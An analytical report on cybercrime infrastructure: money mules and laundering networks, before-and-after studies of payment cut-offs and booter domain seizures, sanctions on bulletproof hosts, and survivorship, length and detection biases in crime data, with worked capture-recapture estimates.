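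**completed thefts = the smaller of (accounts that thieves can enter) and (mules × transfers per mule)**

If thieves have 300,000 passwords and 1,000 mules, and each mule completes one transfer before the bank freezes the account, the thieves can complete 1,000 thefts. They could still complete 1,000 with half as many passwords, but only 500 with half as many mules.

The 2012 paper gives some evidence that the real numbers were this lopsided. Researchers who watched one botnet for ten days saw it collect 8,310 banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and were worth just under $10,000 each to the criminals. Thieves couldn't easily move more money through each mule, because sending too much at once might tempt the mule to keep it and sending it too fast would alert the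 bank.

The paper also argues that emptying an account is hard because sellers offered stolen passwords for 5% of the account balance or less. These prices are weak evidence about mules, because Florêncio and Herley had earlier attributed them to cheating among criminals, since buyers who expect to be cheated won't pay much. The paper's reasoning about reversible transfers is more convincing, although the paper applies it only to American consumers' bank accounts.

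### Instant payments and cryptocurrency

Push payment fraud doesn't need a stolen password, so part of the original argument doesn't apply to it. According to Which?, British victims lost £576.4 million to it in 2025, in 248,070 cases. Nearly all such payments go through Faster Payments, a British system that moves money between banks almost instantly.

Criminals move money through mule accounts quickly. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) analysed £7.2 million that left the accounts of known mules at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. About 28% of the money these accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. Lloyds funded the research, and the data cover only mules it had caught, so the pattern may differ at other banks and among undetected mules.

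Moving money quickly makes each mule more useful, because the mule can pass on several payments before the first victim complains. But 57% of the money left through Faster Payments, mostly for accounts at other firms. Those accounts also need holders, so one theft can use up several mules.

Mules no longer seem scarce in absolute terms. *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* (Rolfe) reports that British firms identified more than 225,000 people as mules in 2024. That is close to the number of push payment frauds in 2025, so criminals may still be using up roughly one mule per fraud. The comparison is crude because mules also move money from other crimes and the firms missed some mules.

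Cryptocurrency hardly appears in the Lloyds data. Mules spent about £58,500 by debit card at cryptocurrency services, less than 1% of the money that left their accounts. But Westmore and Owen could follow the money only one step, so much more of it may have been converted to cryptocurrency later.

Some fraudsters avoid using a mule's bank account by persuading victims to buy cryptocurrency and send it themselves. The payment is irreversible from the start, and a shortage of mules doesn't limit this step. A thief who wants ordinary money still has to convert the coins, which large laundering businesses offer to do.

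### Professional laundering networks

A Spanish case shows that professionals can launder large sums with a small number of mules. In July 2026, police announced that they had broken up a laundering network that had used at least 800 bank accounts, 120 business accounts and 67 outside mules, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). Investigators confirmed that €94 million had passed through the network.

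That is about €1.4 million per mule, or roughly 160 times the $10,000 Krebs reported. Some of the difference arises because members of the network may have held accounts themselves, and because businesses make larger payments than consumers. Even so, the network apparently moved far more money through each recruit than the gangs of 2010 did. It had about 12 bank accounts for every outside mule, so when a bank closed one account, the same person would often have had others.

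The largest laundering service in recent official findings is Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate. In May 2025, FinCEN named it a "primary money laundering concern" and said it had laundered the proceeds of North Korean cyber thefts and of investment scams run from Southeast Asia. Officials estimate that Huione laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025 (AML Intelligence, 2025). This averages about $95 million a month, which is nearly the Spanish network's confirmed total.

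The United States couldn't close Huione's accounts in Cambodia, so it cut off Huione's access to dollars through American banks. Foreign banks normally get that access through a *correspondent account*, which one bank holds at another. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure regarding Huione Group, as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) prohibits American banks from keeping such accounts for Huione and requires them to check that other foreign banks aren't passing on its transactions. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) proposes extending the ban to a company called H-Pay Service and to any "successor entity", presumably because Huione could otherwise escape the ban by starting a new company.

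Estimates for whole countries are much vaguer. Robertson, in *Money mules as a service*, says mule networks launder £10 billion a year in Britain. But *Money mule cases jump as young account holders targeted* gives the same figure, from the National Crime Agency, for all the illegal money laundered in the country, and mules probably move only part of that.

### Mules identified, arrests and money stopped

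Europol has coordinated regular operations against mules since 2016. The table's figure for money stopped in 2023 comes from AEB's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023). The other figures come from the European Banking Federation (2021) and its later announcements *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

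| Operation | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | €67.5 million |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | €17.5 million |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | €32 million |

These columns measure different things. Between 2021 and 2022, the number of mules identified fell by more than half, while arrests rose by 37%. In 2021 and 2023 there was about one arrest for every ten mules identified, though some of the people arrested may have been recruiters. Each operation lasted only a few months, and the participating countries changed from one operation to the next, so none of the figures gives the total number of mules in Europe.

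The amount stopped was between €2,000 and €3,700 per mule identified. Lloyds identified more than 160,000 mule accounts in six years and kept £114 million from fraudsters, a much smaller average of about £700 per account. Either most of these accounts handled small sums, or most of the money had left the accounts by the time the bank noticed.

British counts vary mainly because they use different standards of proof. The FCA reports that 25 firms dropped 194,084 customers they considered mules between January 2022 and September 2023. The firms reported only 37% of them to the National Fraud Database, which lets companies warn each other about fraudsters. To file a case, a firm needs evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, from crime, so the database leaves out many people whom criminals deceived. Firms also differed in how willing they were to file, with one reporting 6%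 of its mules and others more than 66%.

Filings can therefore fall while the number of mules rises. Members filed about 34,000 suspected mule cases in 2024, 8% fewer than in 2023, although the FCA's count of identified mules rose by 23%. *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), by Cifas, the non-profit that runs the database, reports more than 22,000 cases in 2025 under a new mule category, which can't be compared directly with the earlier totals. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of that rise to the new category and to better detection.

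The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) shows that firms ended 453,230 customer relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024/25. That was ten times as many as in 2016/17, but it includes every kind of suspected financial crime, not just money muling.

### How long a mule account lasts

No published study seems to measure a mule account's lifetime *T*, the time from its first criminal payment to its closure. The Lloyds data show how long the money stayed, but an account can stay open long after the money has left. Krebs's finding that most mules handled one transfer suggests a short useful life, but it is more than fifteen years old and comes from mules a journalist could find.

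About 60% of the known mule accounts at Lloyds were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. Most had presumably been in ordinary use for much of that time, so their age doesn't mean that the bank had missed years of laundering. But a strict check on new customers would have come too early to catch most of them.

Banks can also be slow to learn what other banks already know. Only one of the firms in the FCA's 2025 review checked its existing customers against the fraud database in real time. Most of the others missed new warnings about their customers, in one case for more than two years.

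### The account holder and the person in control

Banks are better than hosting companies at identifying account holders, and they can usually give the police a real name and address. NoCash's *Money mules are getting older*, which reproduces a statement by Lloyds, says that criminals rarely open mule accounts with fake identification. Most mule accounts were sold by genuine customers or used normally for a time before stolen money arrived. Banks can count only the fakes they have recognised, but criminals have little need for fake identification when real customers will sell their accounts.

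Banks are much worse at finding out who directs the account. In the Europol operations, police identified one recruiter for every 23 to 57 mules. One recruiter can manage many mules, so this ratio doesn't prove that most recruiters escaped, but knowing the account holder's name evidently isn't enough to identify the person in charge. Device checks help, since one phone logging in to twenty people's accounts is suspicious. But police seized more than 170 phones from the Spanish network, and if it used a different phone for each group of accounts, device checks would have been less useful.

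Banks can close an account or block a payment without knowing who is behind it, but criminals can move to a firm with weaker controls. Smaller payment firms outside Britain's largest banking groups handled about 8% of Faster Payments in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. In the Lloyds data, one firm received 20% of the money that mules sent on through Faster Payments. MaxiDed's merchants similarly spread their servers over hundreds of hosts, but payment firms have a financial regulator that can force weak ones to improve. The FCA fined the digital bank Starling £29 million in 2024 for poor controls on financial crime.

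These detection methods also depend heavily on signs of theft, such as complaints from victims, deposits too large for the customer's income, and money that leaves within minutes. An account that received modest sums and paid a monthly server bill would produce few of these signs, even if its real user was not the person named on it. Mule records are therefore good evidence about how banks handle large flows of stolen money, but weak evidence about whether they would notice a borrowed account with small, regular payments.

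## Before-and-after studies of takedowns and payment cut-offs

When a bank closes a money mule's account, the criminals may use another one, so a count of closed accounts doesn't measure how much crime the closures prevent. To measure that, researchers compare criminal activity before and after someone cuts off a service the criminals depend on, for instance by closing a shop's card account or seizing a website's domain name.

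The comparison needs some care because activity would have changed anyway. What researchers want to know is

**effect = activity after the action − activity expected without it**

and nobody can observe the second quantity. They estimate it from earlier trends and the usual seasonal pattern, or from a comparison group that the action didn't touch.

A British advertising campaign against *booters* had a good comparison group, which was attacks on other countries. Booters are websites that sell *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency paid for search ads in Britain that warned people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on British targets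 stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. Without that comparison, the ads would have seemed to have no effect. They cost only a few thousand pounds, but their effect disappeared soon after they stopped.

### Card payments for goods sold through spam

Around 2010, a lot of spam advertised counterfeit medicines and pirated software. *Affiliate programmes* ran the shops, took the payments and paid spammers a commission, typically 40% of each sale for medicines. Nearly all the revenue came from card payments.

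*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) builds on a 2011 study in which some of the same researchers looked for the spammers' weakest point. For the 2011 study, they bought goods from shops advertised in spam and asked their card issuer which banks had taken the money. The 76 purchases for which they had bank data went through only 13 banks, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam in the study. A seller could replace a domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but the researchers found no payment firm that would open an account for such a seller in less than five days.

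The 2011 study predicted that closing these accounts would work, but few people had tried it. Its concentration figure probably made banks look scarcer than they were, because a seller who is happy with one bank has no reason to use a second. McCoy and colleagues made more purchases over a longer period, from 40 programmes, and found 30 banks.

In late 2011, owners of well-known brands began complaining to the card networks about shops selling counterfeits. A brand owner bought a counterfeit product, and the network identified the shop's bank and threatened the bank with fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained data on about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the shop's account disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened to their own next purchases from the same programme, and did the same for accounts that had disappeared without a complaint.

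| Next purchases from the programme | Account lost without a complaint (185) | Account lost after a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced the programme to change banks but hardly affected whether it kept taking cards. The difference between 18% and 21% is about one of the 48 accounts. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back a tenth of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover chargebacks. A programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

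The averages combine two trades with very different results. Among software sellers, 6 of the 16 accounts that received complaints had no successful purchase afterwards, compared with 8 of the 44 that received none. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so complaints made no visible difference. Sixteen accounts are too few to prove much, but programmes were also telling their spammers to stop sending customers, and someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed.

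McCoy and colleagues credit one large software company's persistence in pursuing every programme and every new account they opened. However, a Latvian bank that several programmes used collapsed in the same month for unrelated reasons, and Visa had tightened its rules that June. The bank's collapse explains why programmes lost an account but not why they struggled to find another. Visa's tighter rules are harder to dismiss as a cause, although they also applied to pharmacies, which coped better.

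Sellers found several ways around the complaints. Two software programmes kept their banks by no longer selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint. Pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from roughly 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study.

Some pharmacies introduced identity checks to keep out undercover buyers. One programme asked new customers for a scan of their photo identification, and a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. The checks also made the measurements less reliable, because a failed purchase might mean either that the shop had no bank or that it had recognised the researchers. The 21% could therefore be too high. The researchers also tested only Visa cards.

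The complaints hurt the pharmacies, though most survived. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) describes a forum post in which the manager of one programme blamed the programme's trouble with card payments on complaints to Visa. But new middlemen appeared in response. By 2016, according to a talk abstract by McCoy (2016), "bullet-proof" card processors had become essential to the profits of shops selling counterfeit goods. Bulletproof hosts had similarly turned to resellers when their own networks became too easy to block.

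### PayPal and the booters

In 2014 most booters took card payments through PayPal. Researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen booters to find their PayPal accounts, and PayPal seized the accounts and the money in them (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017).

The researchers watched 23 booters for about 47 days before the action and 47 days after it began. The average account lasted 7.8 days before and 3.1 days after. The booters tried to keep up by replacing accounts faster, and used 133 new ones after the action began, up from 119 before. These figures allow a rough test of the stock formula, live accounts = r × p × T, because r × p is the number of new accounts a day. The formula gives about 20 live accounts before the action and 9 after. If each booter used one account at a time, 86% of them would have been able to take PayPal before and 38% after. These percentages are close to the results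 of the researchers' daily checks, which found PayPal available 80% of the time before and 37% after.

Seven of the booters closed. The observation period was too short to show whether the effect would last, but a database leaked in a hack of vDOS, perhaps the most successful booter of its time, covers a longer period. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyses that database. vDOS had earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks.

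PayPal's action began to hurt vDOS in August 2015. PayPal income that month was 44% below its average for the previous five months, a drop of $12,458. Bitcoin income rose by 71%, or $6,360, which made up for about half of the loss. The owners tried other card processors, most of which also cut them off. By July 2016 every payment was in bitcoin.

Monthly revenue fell 52%, from a peak of more than $42,000 just before the action to just over $20,000 in the last full month. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the fall a little, since revenue might have declined from there anyway. The fall from the five-month average of about $37,500 was 47%.

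A commenter on KrebsOnSecurity's article objected that vDOS may have been better off at the end, because PayPal had been seizing much of its earlier income and nobody could seize the bitcoin. This is a fair criticism of the revenue figures, but seized balances can't explain why the number of attacks also fell by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000.

Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that vDOS customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to bitcoin, although vDOS accepted it. Many probably found bitcoin too much trouble for a cheap subscription. Some may have gone to a competitor that still accepted PayPal, in which case the 40% overstates the overall reduction in attacks. The database covers only vDOS, so it doesn't show whether they did.

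MaxiDed's customers were less dependent on PayPal because many already paid with WebMoney or bitcoin. Vu and colleagues report that booters have since moved from cards to cryptocurrency because of these cut-offs. Booter customers have had to get used to paying that way, so repeating the PayPal action today would probably achieve much less.

### Seizing the booters' domains

On 14 December 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 web domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first. The police redirected visitors to a warning page hosted by Vu and colleagues, which let them count the visitors.

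Of the 48 booters in the first wave of seizures, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. Their operators had begun to avoid American registrars, which sell domain names and had helped the police. The share of seized domains registered through American registrars fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

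Vu and colleagues used four sources to find out whether attacks declined. Two were networks of decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them. The decoys imitate the badly configured servers that many booters bounce their traffic off to multiply it. The third was alerts from customers of NETSCOUT, a company that protects networks against DDoS attacks, and the fourth was the attack counts that booters publish to attract customers.

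The table compares the drop in weekly attacks after the first wave with the drop estimated by the study's statistical model, which adjusts for trends and season. The percentages in the last column follow from the model's published coefficients.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Simple fall | Fall in the model (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% (3–62%) |
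| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% (13–63%) |
| NETSCOUT, attack type typical of booters | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% (4–26%) |
| Booters' own counts | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% (5–20%) |

The study puts the reduction at 20–40%. It lasted at most about six weeks, and attacks in the Hopscotch data then rose above their earlier level. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

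Even the first effect may be partly seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. In December 2021, when there was no takedown, the same model gives a fall of 37% in the Hopscotch data and 18% in the NETSCOUT data, about as large as the falls after the seizures. The other two sources had no significant fall that Christmas, so they provide better evidence that the seizures had an effect. But the data cover only two Christmases, and one of them followed a takedown, so it is very hard to tell how much attacks normally fall at Christmas. The researchers also chose the length of the effect partly by looking at the data, which tends to make an effect look stronger. They acknowledge that their estimate is an upper bound.

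*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined an earlier operation, the seizure of 15 booter domains, using traffic from two internet providers and an exchange where networks connect. Vu and colleagues write that attack volumes recovered within a few weeks that time too. However, those seizures were also in December, so they don't help much in separating the effect of a takedown from seasonal changes. Police tend to choose that month because more people play online games over the holidays and attacks on gamers increase.

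It is also unclear which part of the 2022 operation had the effect. Police arrested seven people around the time of the first seizures, and the National Crime Agency bought more search ads and set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. The fake sites had only about 7,000 visits in two months, so they can't have caused much of the fall, but they may have made people more suspicious of booters in general.

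### Malware services

Europol coordinates Operation Endgame, a series of police actions against the malware that criminals use to get into computers and steal passwords. In June 2026 the police and private companies targeted three such tools, SocGholish, Amadey and StealC. They acted against 326 servers and 142 domains, according to Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026). They also restricted cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million.

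StealC was a target again less than five months after the police acted against it in June. Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, lists it among three malware networks that Europol and nine countries acted against in November. Zorz (2026), in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, reports that the authorities seized 235 servers in this action. StealC's operators had probably rebuilt it, though the police may also have been removing parts they had missed in June.

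Investigators took a different approach to SocGholish, which spread through hacked websites. *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (Palmer, 2026) reports that they removed it from 15,000 of these sites. The operators could easily rent new servers, but to recover from the clean-up they would have to hack thousands of websites again. It is too early to tell whether the clean-up has had a longer-lasting effect than the server seizures.

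It is much harder to show that a malware service has gone for good, since its operators can wait a year or return under another name. The clearest disappearance in these cases is vDOS, which sold attacks rather than malware. Police arrested two 18-year-old Israelis within hours of KrebsOnSecurity naming them as its owners in September 2016, and the service had not returned when KrebsOnSecurity looked back on the case nine months later. Domain seizures usually leave the operators free to start again, but arrests aren't always necessary. After the first wave of seizures, 23 booters did not return, even though police had arrested only a few people.

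### Sanctions on bulletproof hosts

Governments have recently put much more pressure on bulletproof hosts. Sanctions forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country from dealing with a host, which can cut it off from carriers, address brokers and payment firms. Most of the actions below come from Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*:

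- In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in the same week.
- In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group.
- In November 2025 the same three countries sanctioned Media Land.
- In May 2026 Dutch police arrested two men and seized 800 servers in an investigation of infrastructure linked to Stark Industries, a host under EU sanctions.
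- In July 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three Russians and their hosting services, alleging more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*.
- In October 2026 the FBI seized the main domain of Virtualine.

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after study of these actions comparable to the work on booters, and there are only a few reports of what happened next. Dutch investigators said that another company had taken over Stark's infrastructure after the sanctions. According to Martin, Intel 471 reported in August 2026 that crackdowns had driven customers to newer hosts run by former resellers. Those resellers already knew the customers and the suppliers, so the move was probably easy. If the customers are now spread over more and smaller hosts, the next sanctions will have to cover more companies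 to have the same effect.

Virtualine looked like an unusually valuable target. It had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, linked to bulletproof hosts in 2026, more than any other host that TRM tracked. Of the direct payments it received from customers and other parties that TRM had identified, nearly 44% came from a Russian drug marketplace, about 17% from a sextortion scheme and only about 5% from ransomware groups (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). Virtualine's share of illicit payments is therefore not a measure of its share of cyberattacks. It may have gained customers from the hosts sanctioned in 2025, but the published figures don't cover this.

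The FBI seized Virtualine's domain name but not its servers. Virtualine was still hosting a site that distributed illicit sexual images when prosecutors announced the seizure, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). The announcement also describes a "protection plan" that Virtualine had advertised in March. If police made an official request about a customer, Virtualine promised to move the customer's servers to an unrelated shell company and switch them back on. TRM Labs warned that the seizure made the service harder to find but did not prove that the operator had stopped or that customers had lost their servers.

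TRM's method could help measure the effect, because researchers can keep tracing payments from Virtualine's known customers to see which hosts they pay next. It would miss customers who pay from new wallets or by other means, who may well be the most careful.

### How quickly a replacement can be found

A cut-off works for as long as the target takes to replace what it lost. If an account or domain lasts *L* days on average before somebody closes it, and a replacement takes *R* days, then

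**share of time in service = L / (L + R)**

The two waves of booter seizures were 142 days apart, and the booters in the second wave typically took 42 hours to return. A booter that lost its domain every 142 days and took 42 hours to return each time would be online almost 99% of the time. To keep it offline half the time, police would have to seize each new domain within 42 hours of its appearance, much faster than they have so far.

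Card accounts are harder to replace because substitutes are scarce, which increases *R*. Suppose complaints close a shop's account after 30 days and the shop needs three weeks to find another bank. It can then take cards 59% of the time. If the brand owner reduces *L* by persistently getting each new account closed within a week, that share falls to 25%. The software company was doing roughly this when the programmes gave up.

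The other cases broadly fit this pattern. Browser mining almost disappeared after its main supplier, Coinhive, closed, although Coinhive was not the target of a takedown. PayPal's action worked well against vDOS because most customers didn't want the available substitute, bitcoin. Domains and servers have many good substitutes, and the effects of seizing them were short-lived or are still unknown.

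The number of substitutes may not fully explain why the payment cut-offs worked better. The companies behind them also had more power over the whole market, which may have contributed. Visa could fine a shop's bank in any country where it operated, and PayPal could close any account on its own system, whereas police had to find registrars and hosts that would cooperate.

The formula also leaves out customers who don't come back. The booters that returned after the first wave were online almost continuously but attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had before. Attacks still recovered within six weeks. By the booters' own attack counts, new, smaller booters accounted for much of the recovery. Many customers already knew of other booters, since about a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites had tried more than one of them.

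## Survivorship and detection bias in the crime record

Most evidence on cybercrime comes from operations that lasted long enough or grew large enough for somebody to notice. Police picked the booters they seized in 2022 from among the largest, for example, and researchers could follow those booters because they were easy to find. The evidence leaves out someone who gave up after ten stolen cards all failed, which makes providers' checks look weaker than they are. It also leaves out someone who rented a server under a false name, paid every bill and never drew a complaint, which makes the checks look stronger. Nobody knows how large either group is, so there is no reason to assume that the errors cancel out.

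### Failures and successes that nobody recorded

*Survivorship bias* is the error that comes from studying only the operations that lasted. Suppose 1,000 people try to run spam operations on rented servers, and 20 are still going after a year. A researcher who finds only those 20 will see that all of them got past the sign-up checks, and may conclude that the checks are useless, even though 98% of the operations failed.

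Studying only the survivors can also mislead researchers about which methods work. Suppose 18 of the 20 survivors used stolen identities, as did 882 of the 980 people who failed. Then 2% of the people with stolen identities lasted a year (18 of 900), and so did 2% of the people without them (2 of 100). Stolen identities made no difference in this example, but researchers without data on the failures might conclude that they helped.

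Case reports have this problem badly. Seized records have it less, since MaxiDed's books include merchants who earned nothing, and audit studies avoid it.

*Detection bias* comes from studying only the cases somebody noticed. Suppose a host receives 1,000 fraudulent sign-ups, refuses 600 and admits 400, and later discovers 100 of the 400. Its records then show 700 frauds, of which 100 got in, for a pass rate of 14%. The true rate is 40%. If the host improves its monitoring and discovers 200 of the 400, the recorded pass rate rises to 25%. Publishing that rate would make the host's sign-up check look worse, although the check hasn't changed.

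### Long-lived servers in a snapshot

A survey of whatever is online on a given day has another fault, *length bias*, because a server that stays up for longer is more likely to be up on the day of the survey. Suppose criminals start ten servers a day that last 2 days and ten that last 60. On any day, 20 of the short-lived servers and 600 of the long-lived ones are running, so a snapshot shows 97% long-lived servers. The survey would suggest that abuse desks hardly ever act within two days, when they actually remove half of all servers that quickly. In general,

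**share of a snapshot = share of new servers × lifetime / average lifetime**

which here is 0.5 × 60 / 31, or 97%. The servers in the snapshot last 58 days on average, compared with 31 days for all servers.

The 20,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic caught one reseller running at once are a snapshot of this kind. The number leaves out the accounts that Anthropic had already closed, perhaps within minutes of their opening. The surest way to avoid this bias is to record servers as they open and follow each one until it closes, as MaxiDed's own database did.

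Measurements of how long phishing websites last have been biased. These sites imitate a bank's site to collect passwords. In *How hard can it be to measure phishing?*, Moore and Clayton (2010) describe how they misread their data in an earlier, prize-winning paper. They had found that ordinary phishing sites lasted 58 hours on average. People at the take-down companies that banks hire to remove these sites thought that figure was much too high.

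A year later, the researchers found the reason, which was that the take-down companies had been judging themselves by the sites they knew about. When a company knew about a site that imitated one of its customers, the site lasted 13 hours on average, and more than half of these sites were gone before the researchers could check them. When the company didn't know about the site but a competitor did, it lasted 112 hours.

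The gap was large because the companies didn't share their lists. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, the company with the contract to protect a bank didn't know about more than a third of the pages imitating the bank. If exactly a third were unknown, and the other sites lasted 13 hours on average, the overall average would be 46 hours, about three and a half times the average in the company's own records. These figures all exclude sites that neither company knew about.

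A provider's figure for how fast it removes abuse can be misleading in the same way. It may be accurate for the accounts the provider found, while those it missed stay open for months.

### Capture–recapture

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how much both of them missed. Biologists use the method to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and later check what share of a new catch already has marks. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces the formula to Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. For criminal websites, it becomes

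**estimated total = sites on list A × sites on list B / sites on both lists**

Suppose list A has 400 sites, list B has 300, and 60 sites are on both. List A then contains 20% of B's sites. If it also contains 20% of all the sites that exist, there are 2,000 in total. The two lists together contain 640 different sites, so 1,360, or 68%, are on neither.

*From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which reviews capture-recapture for astronomers, gives two conditions for an unbiased estimate, and criminal websites meet neither. The population must not change between the two counts, and every member must have the same chance of being caught.

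Unequal chances usually make the estimate too low, because both lists tend to catch the same conspicuous sites. Suppose there are really 400 conspicuous sites and 4,000 discreet ones:

| | Conspicuous sites | Discreet sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 400 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| On list A | 200 (50%) | 200 (5%) | 400 |
| On list B | 100 (25%) | 200 (5%) | 300 |
| On both | 50 | 10 | 60 |

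The lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, so the formula still gives 2,000. But the true total is 4,400, and 85% of the sites are on neither list. No one could detect the mistake from the two lists alone.

Lists that copy from each other or share a supplier cause an error in the same direction. Virus Bulletin's *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (2008) examined PhishTank, a public list that anybody can add to. Nearly 3,800 people had taken part over about seven months, but two anti-phishing organisations had supplied well over half of the entries. If either organisation also sends its finds to another list, some of the overlap between that list and PhishTank comes from the organisation reporting the same sites to both.

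Turnover has the opposite effect. A site that closes before the makers of list B start looking can't be on both lists, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Lists that specialise in different targets, such as different countries' banks, also overlap too little.

*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two major phishing reports over 80 days. Because criminals vary their web addresses to get past filters, the study grouped phishing attempts that behaved alike into scams rather than counting each web address. It also grouped the scams' servers into blocks of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. It estimated that the reports covered about 40% of the scams but about 80% of the blocks.

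These two results are compatible because one scam is enough to put a block on a list. If a block contained three scams and each had an independent 40% chance of appearing in the reports, the reports would include the block 78% of the time. A blocklist can therefore cover most of the networks that criminals use and still miss most of the scams. If both reports favoured the same kinds of phishing, a difficulty acknowledged in the study, the true coverage was lower than 40% of scams and 80% of blocks.

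### How little threat lists overlap

Companies try to keep attackers out with *threat-intelligence* lists, which contain internet addresses, domains and files that somebody has linked to attacks. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues) compared 47 free and paid lists of addresses from December 2017 to July 2018. Among lists covering the same type of threat, the share of addresses that appeared on only one list was 73% for machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, 88% for machines that guess passwords, and more than 97% for each of the other four types, including spam and botnets. Data from 2016 gave similar results.

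Small overlaps between the lists suggest that they miss a great deal, but don't prove it, because some entries are wrong and different lists may define a threat differently. To test this better for scanning, the researchers used a *network telescope*, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Honest users have little reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that contacts many of them in a few minutes is probably scanning.

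In three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the scanning lists together contained fewer than 2% of them. The lists covered the busiest scanners better, but still included only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

The lists had 425,286 addresses in those months, of which 363,799 also appeared in the telescope's data. From these numbers, the capture–recapture formula gives about 24 million scanning addresses in total. That is probably too low, because the lists and the telescope are both more likely to record large scanners, though wrong entries on the lists would push the estimate up. As in the botnet counts, an address isn't the same as a machine.

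Expensive lists aren't obviously more complete. High-end vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences forbid customers to share the data. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors, using access that one researcher had as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, yet on average only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the malicious files they linked to those groups appeared in both vendors' data. When both listed the same item, one typically listed it more than a month after the other.

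Over five months of 2018, the vendors had 44 items in common, 13% of one vendor's items and 1.3% of the other's. The formula gives a total of about 26,000 items, seven times as many as the two vendors had between them. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for scanners, because each vendor learns a lot from its own customers' networks. The two may rarely have looked in the same places, which would make the overlap small even if there were few items to find.

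Poor coverage didn't bother the vendors' customers much. In 14 interviews, Bouwman and colleagues found that security staff mainly wanted to save their analysts' time, and a shorter list produces fewer false alarms. A vendor therefore earns little by finding attackers that everyone else has missed. Researchers who start from such lists get a sample shaped by these priorities.

### Who publishes what

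Organisations that hold data on crime also choose what to release. Moore and Clayton found that everyone involved in phishing used measures that suited them:

- Banks published only the money they had finally lost. Insiders said the figure would have been twice as high if banks had been worse at recovering stolen money.
- Security companies published ever-growing counts of malicious domains and web addresses, which made their products look necessary.
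- Some take-down companies counted one fake page hundreds of times because hundreds of web addresses led to it.
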